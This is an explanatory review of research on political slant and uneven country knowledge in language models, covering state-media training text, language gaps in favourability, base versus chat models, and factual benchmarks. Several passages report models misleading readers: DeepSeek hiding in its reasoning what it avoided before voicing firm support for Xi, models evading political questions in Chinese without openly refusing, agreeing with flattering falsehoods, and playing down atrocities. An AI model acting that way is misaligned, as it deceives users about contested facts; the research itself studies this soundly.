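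The gap may also have causes other than state media. People who write in Chinese may think better of China's government for unrelated reasons, and a model would learn that from them too. Post-training could also contribute, and *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) argues that geopolitical bias originates there. In the experiment with Llama 2, scripted news had a larger effect than ordinary Chinese text, which makes the state-media explanation more plausible. But the experiment can't show how much of the gap in a commercial model comes from state media.

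Other researchers have found a similar gap using different methods. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) found that models that handle both images and text framed their answers in line with the Chinese state's position in 15.98% of responses to Chinese prompts and 5.85% of responses to English ones. The gap was about the same wherever the developer was based.

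Questions written by researchers, such as "Is Xi Jinping a dictator?" in the human test, can be blunter than the ones people normally ask, so Waight and colleagues repeated the comparison with questions from real users that mentioned Xi or the Communist Party. They took 822 from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. In Chinese, all four models were again more favourable to China's leaders and institutions.

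In 46 of 98 WildChat conversations about Chinese politics, users asked for a piece of writing, often for school or work. In 29, they wanted information or an opinion, as in "How do you evaluate Li Keqiang?" (a former premier). WildChat's users had agreed to share their conversations in return for free access, so they may not be typical. All the questions were originally in Chinese, so the test shows what Chinese speakers get from these models, and an outside reader might ask different questions.

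### Press freedom in 37 countries

To see whether the pattern extends beyond China, the team chose 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language. Domestic media there probably supply much of a model's training text about national politics in that language. The list includes Norway, Poland, Turkey, Vietnam, Turkmenistan and Haiti. It excludes all the Arabic-speaking countries, as well as Mexico, because most Spanish speakers live elsewhere.

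The team put about 134 questions per country to two GPT models and two Claude models, in both the national language and English. They compared the results with countries' scores on Reporters Without Borders' World Press Freedom Index. The less free a country's press, the more often the models answered more favourably in the national language than in English. In the countries with the freest press, Claude's answers were about equally favourable in both languages, while GPT's tended to be slightly less favourable in the national language.

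This finding is correlational. Press freedom and favourability vary together across countries, but the team could not change a country's press laws to see whether the answers changed. Countries with little press freedom also differ from the others in many other ways. Turkmenistan, for instance, has a language with little text online. A model trained on little Turkmen text might default to bland, positive prose, or its developer might have done less post-training in that language. Either could produce the same pattern without any influence from state media.

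One of the team's checks suggests that models aren't simply more positive in the languages of less free countries. When the team asked about the United States and China in the same 37 languages, the link with press freedom mostly disappeared, although the languages of less free countries did bring somewhat kinder answers about China. The cause therefore seems to involve how text in each language treats the country where it is spoken. That could reflect state control or patriotism among ordinary writers.

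The measure also includes answers about opposition politicians, not just governments. For most countries, around 18 of the 135 or so questions were about these politicians, and a more positive answer about one of them counted as favourable too. The team reports that the overall pattern held across the different question types, and when they replaced the press freedom scores with V-Dem's ratings of censorship and free expression.

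The study uses English as a point of comparison, not as a neutral standard. The judge only picks the more favourable of two answers. Suppose a fair account of some government would score 5 out of 10 for favourability. If the English answer scores 5 and the national-language answer 7, the judge picks the national-language one. It would also do so if the scores were 3 and 5, even though the slant would then be in the English answer. English text has slants of its own, since some of it comes from foreign correspondents, American government broadcasters and Russian state media.

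The team addressed part of this problem by repeating the comparison on 30% of the questions with Spanish or Chinese in place of English. The pattern held, except for Claude Sonnet with Chinese, so it is unlikely to be specific to English. However, neither Spanish nor English is a standard of accuracy.

### The replication on newer models

The paper spent almost a year and a half in review. According to Good Authority, the companies had essentially retired the models it tested by the time it appeared, so the team reran the main tests on newer models and published the results on a website. According to *Model Audit*, a page on that site, all nine newer models gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The nine included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

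Newer models also completed more of the state phrases, but the comparison with older models is not quite fair. As *Memorization Evidence* describes, the newer models were explicitly told to continue the text and could write longer replies. The scoring also now looks for the missing words anywhere in the reply, so a longer reply has more chances to match.

In the cross-national test, the correlation between press freedom and the favourability of national-language answers relative to English ones was -0.89 across 38 countries, apparently the original 37 plus China. This is a very strong relationship, since a correlation of -1 would mean that the countries fell exactly on a downward-sloping line. Squaring the correlation shows that press freedom scores account statistically for about 79% of the variation between countries. A stronger correlation does not make the cause any clearer, however,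 because other factors that vary with press freedom could produce the same pattern.

In the replication, the team also dropped any question that a model refused in either language. In the original study, refusals went to the judge like any other answer and typically lost to a real answer in the other language. A model that declined to assess a president in Vietnamese but gave a lukewarm assessment in English would thus count as more favourable in English.

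Leaving out refused questions removes a distortion but also removes evidence, probably on the most sensitive subjects. *Cross-National Audit* reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% of the questions and GPT-5.5 only 2.5%, so DeepSeek's result omits a third of the test. The team also replaced the single judge with a panel of six models for most of the newer systems. With so many changes, we can't tell whether the gap has grown by comparing old and new scores. The replication does show that the pattern persists in models newer than those in the original paper, although the same researchers ran both studies.

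DeepSeek V4 Pro also shows that a model with only a small gap between languages can still be biased in both. Its Chinese answers about China were more favourable than its English ones only 59% of the time, because the English answers were already strongly favourable. In English it described China's political system as "whole-process people's democracy", a phrase the Chinese government uses. Of the models the team compared, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both Chinese and English.

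### What this means for an outside reader

An outside reader usually asks in English. If the country has a free press, the choice of language may make little difference to how favourable the answer is. But in Vietnam, where the state controls the press, a foreigner who asks in English whether the elections are fair will probably get a more critical answer than a resident who asks the same model in Vietnamese. The foreigner may also get a poor idea of what people in Vietnam are reading about their own government.

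The more critical answer may be no more accurate, and state media can influence it too. Scripted Chinese news also shifted Llama 2's English answers, and chatbots can find state outlets through live search. English answers also have political leanings. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) found that three models' answers about the war in Ukraine shifted with the language of the question. The differences between languages resembled those in public opinion, United Nations votes and aid to Ukraine.

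A country's restrictions on speech can affect a model's answers even when the user is abroad. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, describes tests that Meta's Oversight Board ran from Australia on ten commercial models. The models refused 34% of requests for criticism of politicians in five countries with restrictive speech laws, compared with 14% for five freer countries. Two models refused none. The requests were for political material such as protest flyers, so the figures may not apply to someone who only wants an explanation.

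A reader can ask a model the same question in English and in the national language, and have the second answer translated. If the answers disagree, for example about whether local elections are fair, the reader has a claim to check elsewhere but does not yet know which answer is right. Agreement is only weak confirmation, since a model like DeepSeek V4 Pro can have the same slant in both languages.

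The effect of state-controlled media on models' answers depends on the country. Waight and colleagues expect state influence to be strongest where an institution produces a lot of consistently worded text in a language with little training text and few speakers elsewhere. Spanish has plenty of text from many countries, so state influence probably affects answers to the Norwegian reader's question about Mexican judges less than it would affect answers about Turkmenistan. The study offers little guidance on asking about Turkmenistan in Norwegian rather than English, because its Norwegian questions were only about Norway, the United States and China.

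## How later training and the language of the question change a model's stance

The experiments with state media changed a model's pretraining. Researchers have often assumed that political slant comes from the training text alone. Testing this requires comparing a base model with the chat model its developer made from it, which outsiders can do only when both are free to download.

### Base models and chat models compared

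In *It's the humans, not the data*, published in May 2026, Bladon and Bent compared seven pairs of small models. Three pairs came from Western companies (Meta, Google and France's Mistral) and four from Chinese ones (Alibaba, Baichuan, Zhipu and 01.AI). Each model read short accounts of a dispute between two countries and had to say which country acted more justifiably. In one account, a military aircraft from country A enters country B's airspace and B shoots it down. A blames a navigation error, and B calls the intrusion deliberate. Bladon and Bent filled in the names of eight countries, which make 28 possible pairs, and ran the test in English, French and Chinese.

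They also checked whether the wording of the questions affected the answers. Each country appeared both first and second, and as both aggressor and defender. The models had to choose which country acted more justifiably and, separately, which acted less justifiably, so a model that favours China should choose China on the first question and its opponent on the second. Only 31 of the 79 accounts reliably produced that reversal, and the main results come from those 31.

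The score is the log-odds of the model's answer, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities it assigns to "A" and "B" as the next token. Zero means that both countries are equally likely, and a positive score on China means that the model gives China the higher probability.

When asked in English, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored -0.15 on China before post-training and +2.91 after it. The first score means the model had a 46% chance of choosing China over its opponent, or odds of 0.86 to 1. The second means a 95% chance, or odds of about 18 to 1. The paper's abstract describes an 18-fold shift, but 18 to 1 is the odds after post-training, and the increase was about 21-fold.

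None of the other Chinese models changed as much:

| Model and developer | Odds of choosing China, base model | Odds of choosing China, chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | 0.86 to 1 | 18 to 1 |
| Baichuan 2 (Baichuan) | 0.78 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |
| GLM 4 (Zhipu) | 0.23 to 1 | 0.90 to 1 |
| Yi 1.5 (01.AI) | 0.63 to 1 | 0.49 to 1 |

Post-training moved Qwen, Baichuan and GLM towards China, but only Qwen ended up clearly favouring it. Yi moved slightly away from China, and all three Western models moved away by larger amounts. Bladon and Bent therefore count six of the seven companies as shifting their models towards their own country or region.

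For the Western companies, the count of six out of seven only means a shift away from China. When asked in English, Mistral's chat model had odds of about 4 to 1 against France. The odds favoured France (1.6 to 1) only when the questions were in French. Six out of seven is also weak evidence. If each model were equally likely to shift either way, a split at least that lopsided would occur one time in eight. A test that accounts for the size of the shifts gives somewhat stronger support (p = 0.032).

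The paper describes the base models as close to neutral, apart from GLM's, which may already have been trained on some post-training data. The other six all leaned slightly against China, though, and the furthest from neutral had odds of about 2 to 1 against it. Pretraining apparently gave the models some preference, which post-training then changed by very different amounts.

Qwen still favoured China when told to answer as neutrally as possible, though its odds of choosing China fell from about 22 to 1 to about 4 to 1. Among invented countries, it was most favourable to "Zhaodong", which sounds Chinese, and least favourable to "Bretherland", which sounds English, while Mistral's model did roughly the reverse. Alibaba may not have intended this preference, since training a model to be helpful or cautious could change how it treats countries as a side effect.

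### What a forced choice leaves out

Forcing a model to choose between two countries makes it take a side even when it would ordinarily criticise both. In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) asked four models to choose between two national views of a historical event, or to answer that both were equally correct or both were wrong. On 14 events involving the United States and China, a much larger version of Qwen 2.5 chose "equally correct" 38% of the time, the American view 31% and the Chinese view 21%. GPT-4o mini chose the American view 81% of the time and never answered that both views were correct or that both were wrong. GigaChat-Max, a Russian model, chose the American view over the Soviet one 64% of the time, which does not fit the idea that models side with their developer's country.

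The probability a model gives a single letter can also differ from what it writes when asked to explain its choice. Bladon and Bent asked the chat models to give one or two sentences of reasoning before choosing. The small Qwen model then chose China only about half the time. It tended to pick whichever country was labelled B and wrote a justification to match. Bladon and Bent still found a preference for China, with odds of about 2.3 to 1, in the probabilities at the point where Qwen wrote its letter, but this preference didn't show consistently in the text a reader sees.

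The opposite happened with GLM. It was almost neutral in the forced choice, but after it wrote out its reasoning, its odds were about 12 to 1 against China. A forced-choice score can therefore overstate or understate the slant in a written answer. It also doesn't measure whether the answer is accurate, explains the other side's case or leaves out something important.

The subject matter also limits what the study can show about domestic politics. Most of the accounts describe clashes between states, and the design left out Taiwan, Tiananmen, Xinjiang and Hong Kong. A model could favour China in an airspace dispute and still describe Chinese courts accurately.

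### Which country a model assumes

A model can also mislead by answering about the wrong country. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) tested this with LocQA, a set of 44 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as "Who was the first president?" and "What is the legal drinking age?" The questions never name a country. The team had them translated into 12 languages, collected the correct answers for 49 countries and regions, and asked 32 models the questions.

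In the 11 languages other than English, 50% of the models' responses included the American answer. Some overlap is legitimate. Indonesia's drinking age, for example, is 21, as in the United States. If the models had favoured no country, about 26% of responses would have matched the American answer. The excess ranged from roughly zero for Falcon 3 to 42 percentage points for Grok 4, and was among the largest on questions about government and infrastructure.

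The most common problem, in 17.5% of all responses, was that models gave the correct local answer but needlessly added the American one. In 6.5%, models gave the American answer instead of the local one. One model, asked in French when "the constitution" was signed, gave the date of the American constitution.

Among countries that share a language, the models favoured those with more people. The score for how often a country's answers appeared correlated at 0.64 with the logarithm of its population, so a modestly higher score tended to go with a population several times larger. In Spanish, answers from Mexico, Spain and Argentina appeared more often than expected, while those from Honduras, Bolivia and Nicaragua appeared less often. In French, the models favoured France over Haiti, Mali and Congo.

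Mor-Lan and colleagues also compared base models with their post-trained versions. Post-training increased the American share but reduced the differences between countries that share a language. This seems to be because post-trained models list more answers. A base model may give only the answer for France, whereas a chat model may add answers for Belgium, Canada and the United States. The more a model's lists grew, the more its American answers tended to increase, with a correlation of 0.95. Because the test counts any response that mentions the American answer, some of the "American bias" comes from models giving extra examples, most often from the United States.

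An outside reader who asks about Mexico will usually name it, which removes most of the ambiguity. But models still gave some American answers when the team named the country in the question. A model making this kind of mistake might say that Mexican justices serve for life, as US Supreme Court justices do. Among models that got more than 70% of these questions right, the more accurate ones made fewer errors, but a larger share of those errors were American answers.

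### The developer's country and the language of the question

Free-text answers give a better idea of what readers see. In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) took 60 political issues from American and Chinese news and put them into everyday writing requests, such as a letter to the user's boss or a report outline. Two American and two Chinese models each answered 36,000 requests, half in English and half in Chinese. A language model then labelled each answer as favourable, neutral or critical towards the issue.

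These are the shares of favourable texts on the China-related issues, combining "only pro" and "mostly pro":

| Model | Asked in English | Asked in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 11.2% | 31.3% |
| Llama 3.3 | 11.9% | 22.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 16.1% | 38.0% |
| Qwen 3 | 12.8% | 39.0% |

In English, the four models produced fairly similar mixes of stances, and every model produced neutral texts most often in both languages. Changing the language made slightly more difference than changing from an American to a Chinese developer. The average effect was 0.0663 for language and 0.0559 for the developer's country, on a scale where zero means that two sets of texts have the same mix of stances.

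Whether language or the developer's country had the larger effect depended on the issue. Language mattered more for texts about Xi Jinping's approach to governance and China's handling of COVID-19, while the developer's country mattered more for texts about American economic policy and American influence in Latin America. The results on American issues are harder to interpret because the list of those issues came from Chinese newspapers and includes topics such as China's panda diplomacy, so a text that is favourable towards its topic isn't necessarily favourable to the United States.

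*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) found that when models described political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations, their moral judgements varied with both the developer's region and the language of the question.

Bladon and Bent's results on language were less regular. Asking in Chinese made five of the seven chat models more favourable to China, but made Qwen and Baichuan less so. Qwen's odds of choosing China fell from 18 to 1 in English to about 7 to 1 in Chinese. All seven base models, however, moved towards China when asked in Chinese. Most shifts were small, but their shared direction suggests that pretraining contributes to the language effect. This is consistent with the Llama experiment with scripted news.

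Whether a model appears to favour its home country can depend on the comparison a researcher chooses. In *Do language models favor their home countries?*, Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025) had four models rate world leaders and countries from 1 (very unfavourable) to 5 (very favourable) in March 2025. DeepSeek gave Xi Jinping higher ratings than GPT-4o, Grok or Mistral did, but it rated Emmanuel Macron above Xi and gave Taiwan and Japan its highest country ratings. Mistral, a French model, rated Macron no higher than the other models did. Grok rated Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelenskyy very favourably while Elon Musk, who runs Grok's developer, was criticising him.

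DeepSeek thus rates Xi more favourably than other models do, but not more favourably than it rates other leaders. Its ratings of Xi and China also rose when the questions were in Chinese. However, numerical ratings are a poor guide to written answers. In one exchange, DeepSeek mentioned avoiding comment on Xi's domestic policies in its intermediate reasoning, then declared firm support for his leadership in its final answer. A reader who saw only the answer would not know what the model had left out.

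Chang and colleagues also tested whether a model's view of a leader affects its accuracy. They told DeepSeek and GPT-4o how favourably to regard a leader, then asked how far the models agreed with false claims. The more favourable the assigned view, the more both models agreed with flattering falsehoods, such as the claim that Vladimir Putin rides bears. A favourable stance can therefore lead a model into error, though assigning a stance in the prompt is not the same as training a model to hold it.

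Some of the differences between languages come from what models decline to discuss. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) tested four Chinese models and found that they neither did what the user asked nor openly refused in 23% of their political answers in Chinese, compared with 2% in English. A count of refusals would miss these answers, and a reader might miss them too. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% in English. CAISI found very little censorship in the model's Spanish or Arabic answers.

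A company can also block a question before the model answers it. In *InfoOps Bench* (2026), Moonshot's filter kept Kimi K3 from responding to 55 of 200 prompts containing claims critical of China. Such a filter is part of the service, so blocked prompts are not evidence of what the model learned in either stage of training.

### The case for pretraining

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, compared the stances in training text with those of the models trained on it. They sampled documents from the training text of three open models and classified each document's position on eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare. They also asked the models whether they agreed with 239 statements from voting guides in seven European countries.

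When the text leaned strongly one way on an issue, the model tended to as well, with an average correlation of 0.88. For OLMo 3, whose developers publish the data from each stage, the correlation was already 0.91 in the base model and reached 0.96 after training on example answers. Each correlation is based on only eight issues, and none can show that the text caused the stance.

Post-training data may still strengthen a slant. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 1.8 to 1 in OLMo 3's main pretraining collection and by 6.3 to 1 in its example answers. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025), an earlier study of OLMo's views on US Supreme Court cases, found no significant link between those views and the post-training data. But the study had little relevant data, since one of the two post-training datasets had relevant documents for 15 of the 32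 cases and the other for only 10.

*Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (Lerner and Yvon, 2026) measured how well five base models and their post-trained versions predict politicians' words, rather than asking the models for opinions. It used party programmes and parliamentary debates in 37 languages. Its main measure, perplexity, is low when a model assigns high probability to the words that come next. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

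In party programmes from ten languages, social democratic texts were usually the easiest for models to predict, and nationalist and radical-right texts the hardest. Difficulty did not rise steadily from left to right. In the European Parliament, speeches by the large centre-left and centre-right groups were the easiest to predict (they had the lowest perplexity), while those by the Greens, the liberals and the radical left were harder. One likely reason is that models have seen more text resembling the speeches of large mainstream parties.

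A model can easily predict the slogans of a party that it criticises in its answers, so perplexity does not measure disapproval. However, Lerner and Yvon found that the groups whose speeches had higher perplexity also tended to get worse machine translations. An outside reader who relies on a model for translation may therefore get a less faithful version of a small nationalist party's speech than of a large mainstream party's.

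In the European Parliament data, post-training barely changed which parties were hard to predict. Perplexities before and after post-training had a correlation of 0.97 to 0.99. Lerner and Yvon conclude that the unequal treatment of parties comes from pretraining, whereas Bladon and Bent conclude that geopolitical bias comes from post-training.

### How far the findings conflict

As general claims about where political slant comes from, those conclusions contradict each other. The measurements behind them mostly do not, because they concern different things:

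| Study | What it measured | Effect of post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Bladon and Bent | Preference between two states | Large in some models, small in others |
| Mor-Lan and colleagues | Country assumed when none is named | More American answers, smaller gaps within a language |
| Ceron and colleagues | Stance on eight policy issues | Same direction, different strength |
| Lerner and Yvon | Predictability of party texts | Almost no change in the order of parties |
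| Lim and Röttger | Favourability of free text | Not separated from pretraining |
| Chang and colleagues | Ratings of leaders and countries | Not separated from pretraining |

The two studies also use different statistics. A correlation shows whether parties or issues keep their relative positions, so it can stay high even when every score changes a lot. In Lerner and Yvon's data, post-training raised the perplexity of Google's Gemma 3 roughly fourfold for every group in the European Parliament, but the correlation was still 0.97. Bladon and Bent measured how far a score moved, which a correlation largely does not measure.

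The more serious disagreement is over whether base models have political preferences at all. Base models are hard to question because they continue text instead of answering. Lerner and Yvon cite Labat and others' finding that base models' survey answers changed too much with the wording to be usable. In Bladon and Bent's test, Mistral's base model gave almost no probability to either "A" or "B", so its score means little. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that post-training might sometimes reveal a preference the base model already had.

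That explanation works less well for Qwen, whose base model put over 99% of its probability on the two letters and split it almost evenly. The evidence suggests that post-training can create a strong preference between states in some models. Pretraining may not be neutral either, because the Llama experiment changed answers about China through pretraining text alone.

Post-training has several steps, and Bladon and Bent could not tell which one mattered. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the stances of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models through the process, using 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion. Training on example answers changed stances the most, and quickly. When a small Llama model was trained on WildChat's conversations with ChatGPT, the share of neutral answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, nearly all of it in the first tenth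 of the training. With a different set of examples, the neutral share hardly changed and support for immigration rose by 15 points.

Later training on ratings usually changed stances less, because the preferred and rejected answers tended to take the same position. When the team built a dataset where the two answers took opposite positions, training on ratings could change a model's stance too. Developers can therefore shift a model's politics at either step, including by accident if they copy example answers from another company's chatbot. The study did not cover disputes between countries, so it does not show which step made Qwen favour China.

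## Tests of what models remember about events in different countries

A model with no political slant can still be wrong about what happened in a country. Researchers measure how often this happens by asking models about events in many countries and having them answer from memory. *TiEBe*, the Timely Events Benchmark (Almeida, Bonás and colleagues, 2025), covers events in 22 countries between 2015 and April 2025.

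### From Wikipedia's yearly pages to a score

Wikipedia has pages that list a country's notable events in a given year, such as "2019 in Mexico". The team took about 21,000 events from these pages, covering the three most populous countries in each of seven regions, plus Portugal and a "World" category. Most events come with links to news articles. When the team could still download a cited article, they gave it to DeepSeek-V3, a language model made in China, which wrote questions and answers from it in English. They told it to avoid very specific questions and anything unsettled or likely to change, such as a current death toll. This produced 17,370 questions. For 16 countries, DeepSeek-V3 then translated the questions into a national language.

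Nine models answered the questions. DeepSeek-V3 also judged the answers by comparing each with the expected one, and marked refusals as wrong. To check its judgments, a person graded 200 of the answers. DeepSeek-V3 was slightly stricter than the person, accepting 53.0% of the answers while the person accepted 58.5%, and they disagreed on 11.5%. This would distort the comparison between countries only if DeepSeek-V3 were stricter about some countries than others, and 200 answers (about nine per country) are too few to tell.

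Accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower for 12 of the 22 countries than for the United States. The largest gap was 41 points, which the paper illustrates with the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

Those figures include events that some of the models could not have known about. GPT-4o's training text ends in October 2023, for instance, and GPT-4.1's in mid-2024. This affects some countries' scores more than others, because the share of recent questions varies widely. Events from 2023 onwards make up 78% of the questions about the Congo, 31% of those about the United States and 15% of those about Mexico. A model with an early cutoff would score badly on the Congo even if it knew the country's earlier history well.

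A fairer comparison uses only events before 2023, which fall before every model's cutoff. On those events, scores for nine countries were at least 20 points below the score for the United States, and the largest gap was 40 points. Cutoff dates therefore explain little of the difference between countries. They explain much more of the difference between models, since GPT-4.1's lead over GPT-4o shrank from 14 points to 2 when later events were excluded.

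Excluding recent events also leaves some countries with very few questions. The Congo has about 31 in English, so chance alone could easily shift its score by 15 points. A 40-point gap is too large to dismiss as chance, but the exact order of the lowest-scoring countries means little.

The questions also depend on which events Wikipedia's volunteers chose to list. The volunteers listed 4,466 events for the United Kingdom and 65 for Papua New Guinea, and about three quarters of the questions on Mexico concern 2018 to 2020. Each country has its own questions, so some of the gaps between countries may arise because some sets of questions are harder than others.

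### National wealth and language

Almeida and colleagues compared the models' average accuracy on pre-2023 events with national statistics. They used rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists put the countries in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. For questions in English, accuracy had a correlation of 0.73 with gross domestic product (GDP) and 0.15 with population. With only 22 countries, a correlation of 0.15 is indistinguishable from zero.

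GDP here is a country's total output, not output per person, so India ranks far above New Zealand. The correlation with the Human Development Index, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy, was lower, at 0.55. The correlation with GDP may arise because large economies attract more news coverage, but the study did not measure how much text about each country the models were trained on.

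*WorldBench* (Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi, 2024), an earlier benchmark, tested 20 models released in 2023 on the same 11 World Bank statistics, including unemployment and the share of women in parliament, for about 200 countries. Error was the difference between the model's number and the true one, divided by the larger of the two, so a model that answers 20% when the truth is 25% has an error of 0.2. The average error was 0.32 for North America and 0.46 for Sub-Saharan Africa.

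Errors in *WorldBench* were larger for poorer countries but only weakly correlated with total GDP (-0.19). This differs from the *TiEBe* result, perhaps because the World Bank publishes the same kinds of statistics for every country, however little news the country generates. The studies also calculated their correlations differently. *WorldBench* used raw GDP figures, so a few very large economies could dominate the result.

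Asking the *TiEBe* questions in the national language instead of English changed average accuracy by less than three points in 10 of the 16 countries. Accuracy fell sharply in Amharic, used for Ethiopia, and Tok Pisin, used for Papua New Guinea. DeepSeek-V3 translated the questions and graded the answers, so its own mistakes in these two languages may account for part of the drop. Outside readers can avoid the drop by asking in English, but the gap in accuracy between countries remains.

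### Contested history

Remembering that an event took place is easier than describing it accurately when a government has promoted a false version. In *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026) collected 500 contested events from 45 countries and regions, and wrote a factual and a revisionist account of each. They gave five small or medium-sized models 11 requests about each event, including a plain question and requests for a textbook chapter and a museum label. Three language models judged, by majority vote, whether each answer was closer to the factual account or the revisionist one.

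When the requests were neutral, between 11% and 32% of answers failed this test, depending on the model. Only seven countries have more than five events:

| Country | Events | Answers not closer to the factual account |
|---|---|---|
| Guinea | 50 | 38.4% |
| North Korea | 40 | 22.1% |
| Philippines | 30 | 19.9% |
| China | 100 | 17.8% |
| Japan | 50 | 15.6% |
| Russia / Soviet Union | 76 | 12.2% |
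| Germany | 75 | 11.4% |

The rates for the other countries are too unreliable to use. Iran's is the highest of all, at 52.7%, but it is based on one event. Estonia's rate (49.1%) is based on three events, and those for Croatia (38.2%) and the United Kingdom (22.7%) on two each. Each event produces 55 answers, which makes the percentages look more reliable than they are.

Guinea's rate is based on enough events, but it may reflect ignorance more than revisionism. The paper's example of a failure shows how the two can be confused. In 1957 a tank of nuclear waste exploded in the Urals, and Soviet officials hid the disaster. A request for a museum label mentioned only "a significant industrial accident" in the Soviet Union that year, and the model made up a burst dam. It had apparently guessed wrong rather than repeated a Soviet claim.

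Ortu and colleagues suggest that such failures may be more common for countries with little documentation in English. Errors in the dataset may also contribute, since no professional historians worked on it. For example, one entry is titled "Guinea's 1960 'Cultural Revolution'", but its factual account dates the event to 1968.

Models rarely endorsed the revisionist account outright. In 72% to 86% of failed answers, depending on the model, they played down or left out the worst facts, or treated the two accounts as equally valid. A reader unfamiliar with the country would have trouble noticing either problem.

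### Political facts volunteered by GPT-4.1

All these tests cover only questions that researchers thought of. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) examined GPTKB, a database of 100 million statements drawn from GPT-4.1. GPTKB's makers started with one subject, asked the model for facts about it, and then asked about each new name that came up. The audit used another model, Llama 3.1 70B, to compare samples of the statements with web search results.

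About 75% of the statements were true. Of the seven subject areas, politics had the highest share of false statements, 27.3%, but this is weak evidence that the model is unusually bad at politics. Politics also had the third-highest share of true statements, 72.7%. Its error rate is high relative to other subjects partly because the judge rated none of the political statements "plausible", the middle category. The paper doesn't give the number of political statements, but the percentages would fit 3 false statements out of 11. It also doesn't give error rates by country.

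Ghosh and colleagues examined 50 statements that they could not verify and found that 32 gave a wrong answer about a real subject, usually by naming something related to the right answer. One named William McKinley, the US president who died in 1901, as the current representative of an Ohio district that he had never represented. An American would spot this, but a reader from outside Mexico might miss a similar mistake about a Mexican senator.

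The database also contains far more about some countries than others. Of the nationalities it records, 31.5% are American and 3.6% are Indian, although India has about four times as many people as the United States. Its makers asked for facts in English, which probably increased the imbalance.

### Has the gap narrowed in newer models?

The newest models tested in *TiEBe* date from April 2025. The best evidence on 2026 models comes from *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026), which collects more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions from 86 countries, largely from school, university and licensing exams. It separates facts about a place that are widely documented in English from facts found mainly in local sources. Every model did worse on the local facts, by an average of 14.5 percentage points for four commercial models and 14.4 for the open-weight models, which anyone can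 download.

Those averages suggest that stronger models know more but have the same gap. Individual models show a less regular pattern:

| Model | Widely documented facts | Local facts | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.4% | 29.5% | 8.9 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 66.9% | 43.0% | 23.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 80.0% | 57.0% | 23.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.3% | 67.0% | 16.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.1% | 72.5% | 13.6 |
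| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 86.4% | 75.2% | 11.2 |

The gap is small for Llama because its scores on both kinds of question are close to the 25% expected from guessing. The gap is largest for mid-scoring models and smaller again for the strongest.

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, offer a formula that would produce this pattern. They asked 38 models for academic references on 24 topics and checked whether the references were real. For 16 of the models, they fitted this equation:

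quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

P is the number of parameters in the model, S is the number of academic works on the topic (a stand-in for how often the topic appears in training text), and α, β and γ are fitted constants. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Model size and topic frequency together accounted for 60% of the variation in quality.

According to the formula, a larger model recalls more about every topic but still recalls less about rare topics than common ones. The benefit of extra coverage is proportional to q(1 − q), where q is the current quality. This product is 0.25 at 50% quality and 0.09 at 90%, so extra coverage helps a middling model nearly three times as much as a very good one. The gap between common and rare topics should therefore widen as quality rises from a low level and narrow as it approaches 100%. But the formula comes from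 academic references and may not carry over to politics.

Models clearly remember more than they used to. The gap between their recall of well-documented facts and local ones appears smaller in the strongest models than in middling ones, though it has not closed. It is harder to say whether the gap between countries has narrowed. Romanou and colleagues warn against comparing countries on their test, because each country's questions come from different exams.

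Two other benchmarks give mixed results. *ListQA* (2026), which tests whether models can recall lists of facts from Wikipedia, found that models of every family and size did worst on African and Asian questions, though 78% of its questions are about North America. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), one small model, Velvet-14B, did better on African questions (66%) than on European questions (59%). The apparent gap between regions can evidently depend on who chooses the questions.

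The strongest models now seem to do worse on local facts when asked in English. In *INCLUDE-2.0*, the four commercial models scored 6 to 12 points lower on these questions in English than in the original language. Some of this gap may be due to the translations, which GPT-5.5 made without a full human check. For example, a local term may lose its meaning in English, and a reader from outside the country is unlikely to know the original term.

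### Recalling an event and understanding a country's politics

A test question about an event names the event, so the model doesn't have to identify it. A model asked when Mexico first elected its judges only has to supply a date. When the Norwegian reader asks why Mexico reformed its judiciary, the model has to decide which earlier events matter, such as the court rulings against López Obrador's projects, and how they are connected. A model that knows the date of every ruling could still leave all of them out of its explanation.

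The *TiEBe* instructions also excluded questions without a definitive answer, which left out most disputes about motives or about who really holds power. Even a low score is ambiguous, since a model may miss a question about one minister's resignation and still describe the party system correctly. But a model that doesn't know about most of a country's recent events is unlikely to explain its current politics well.

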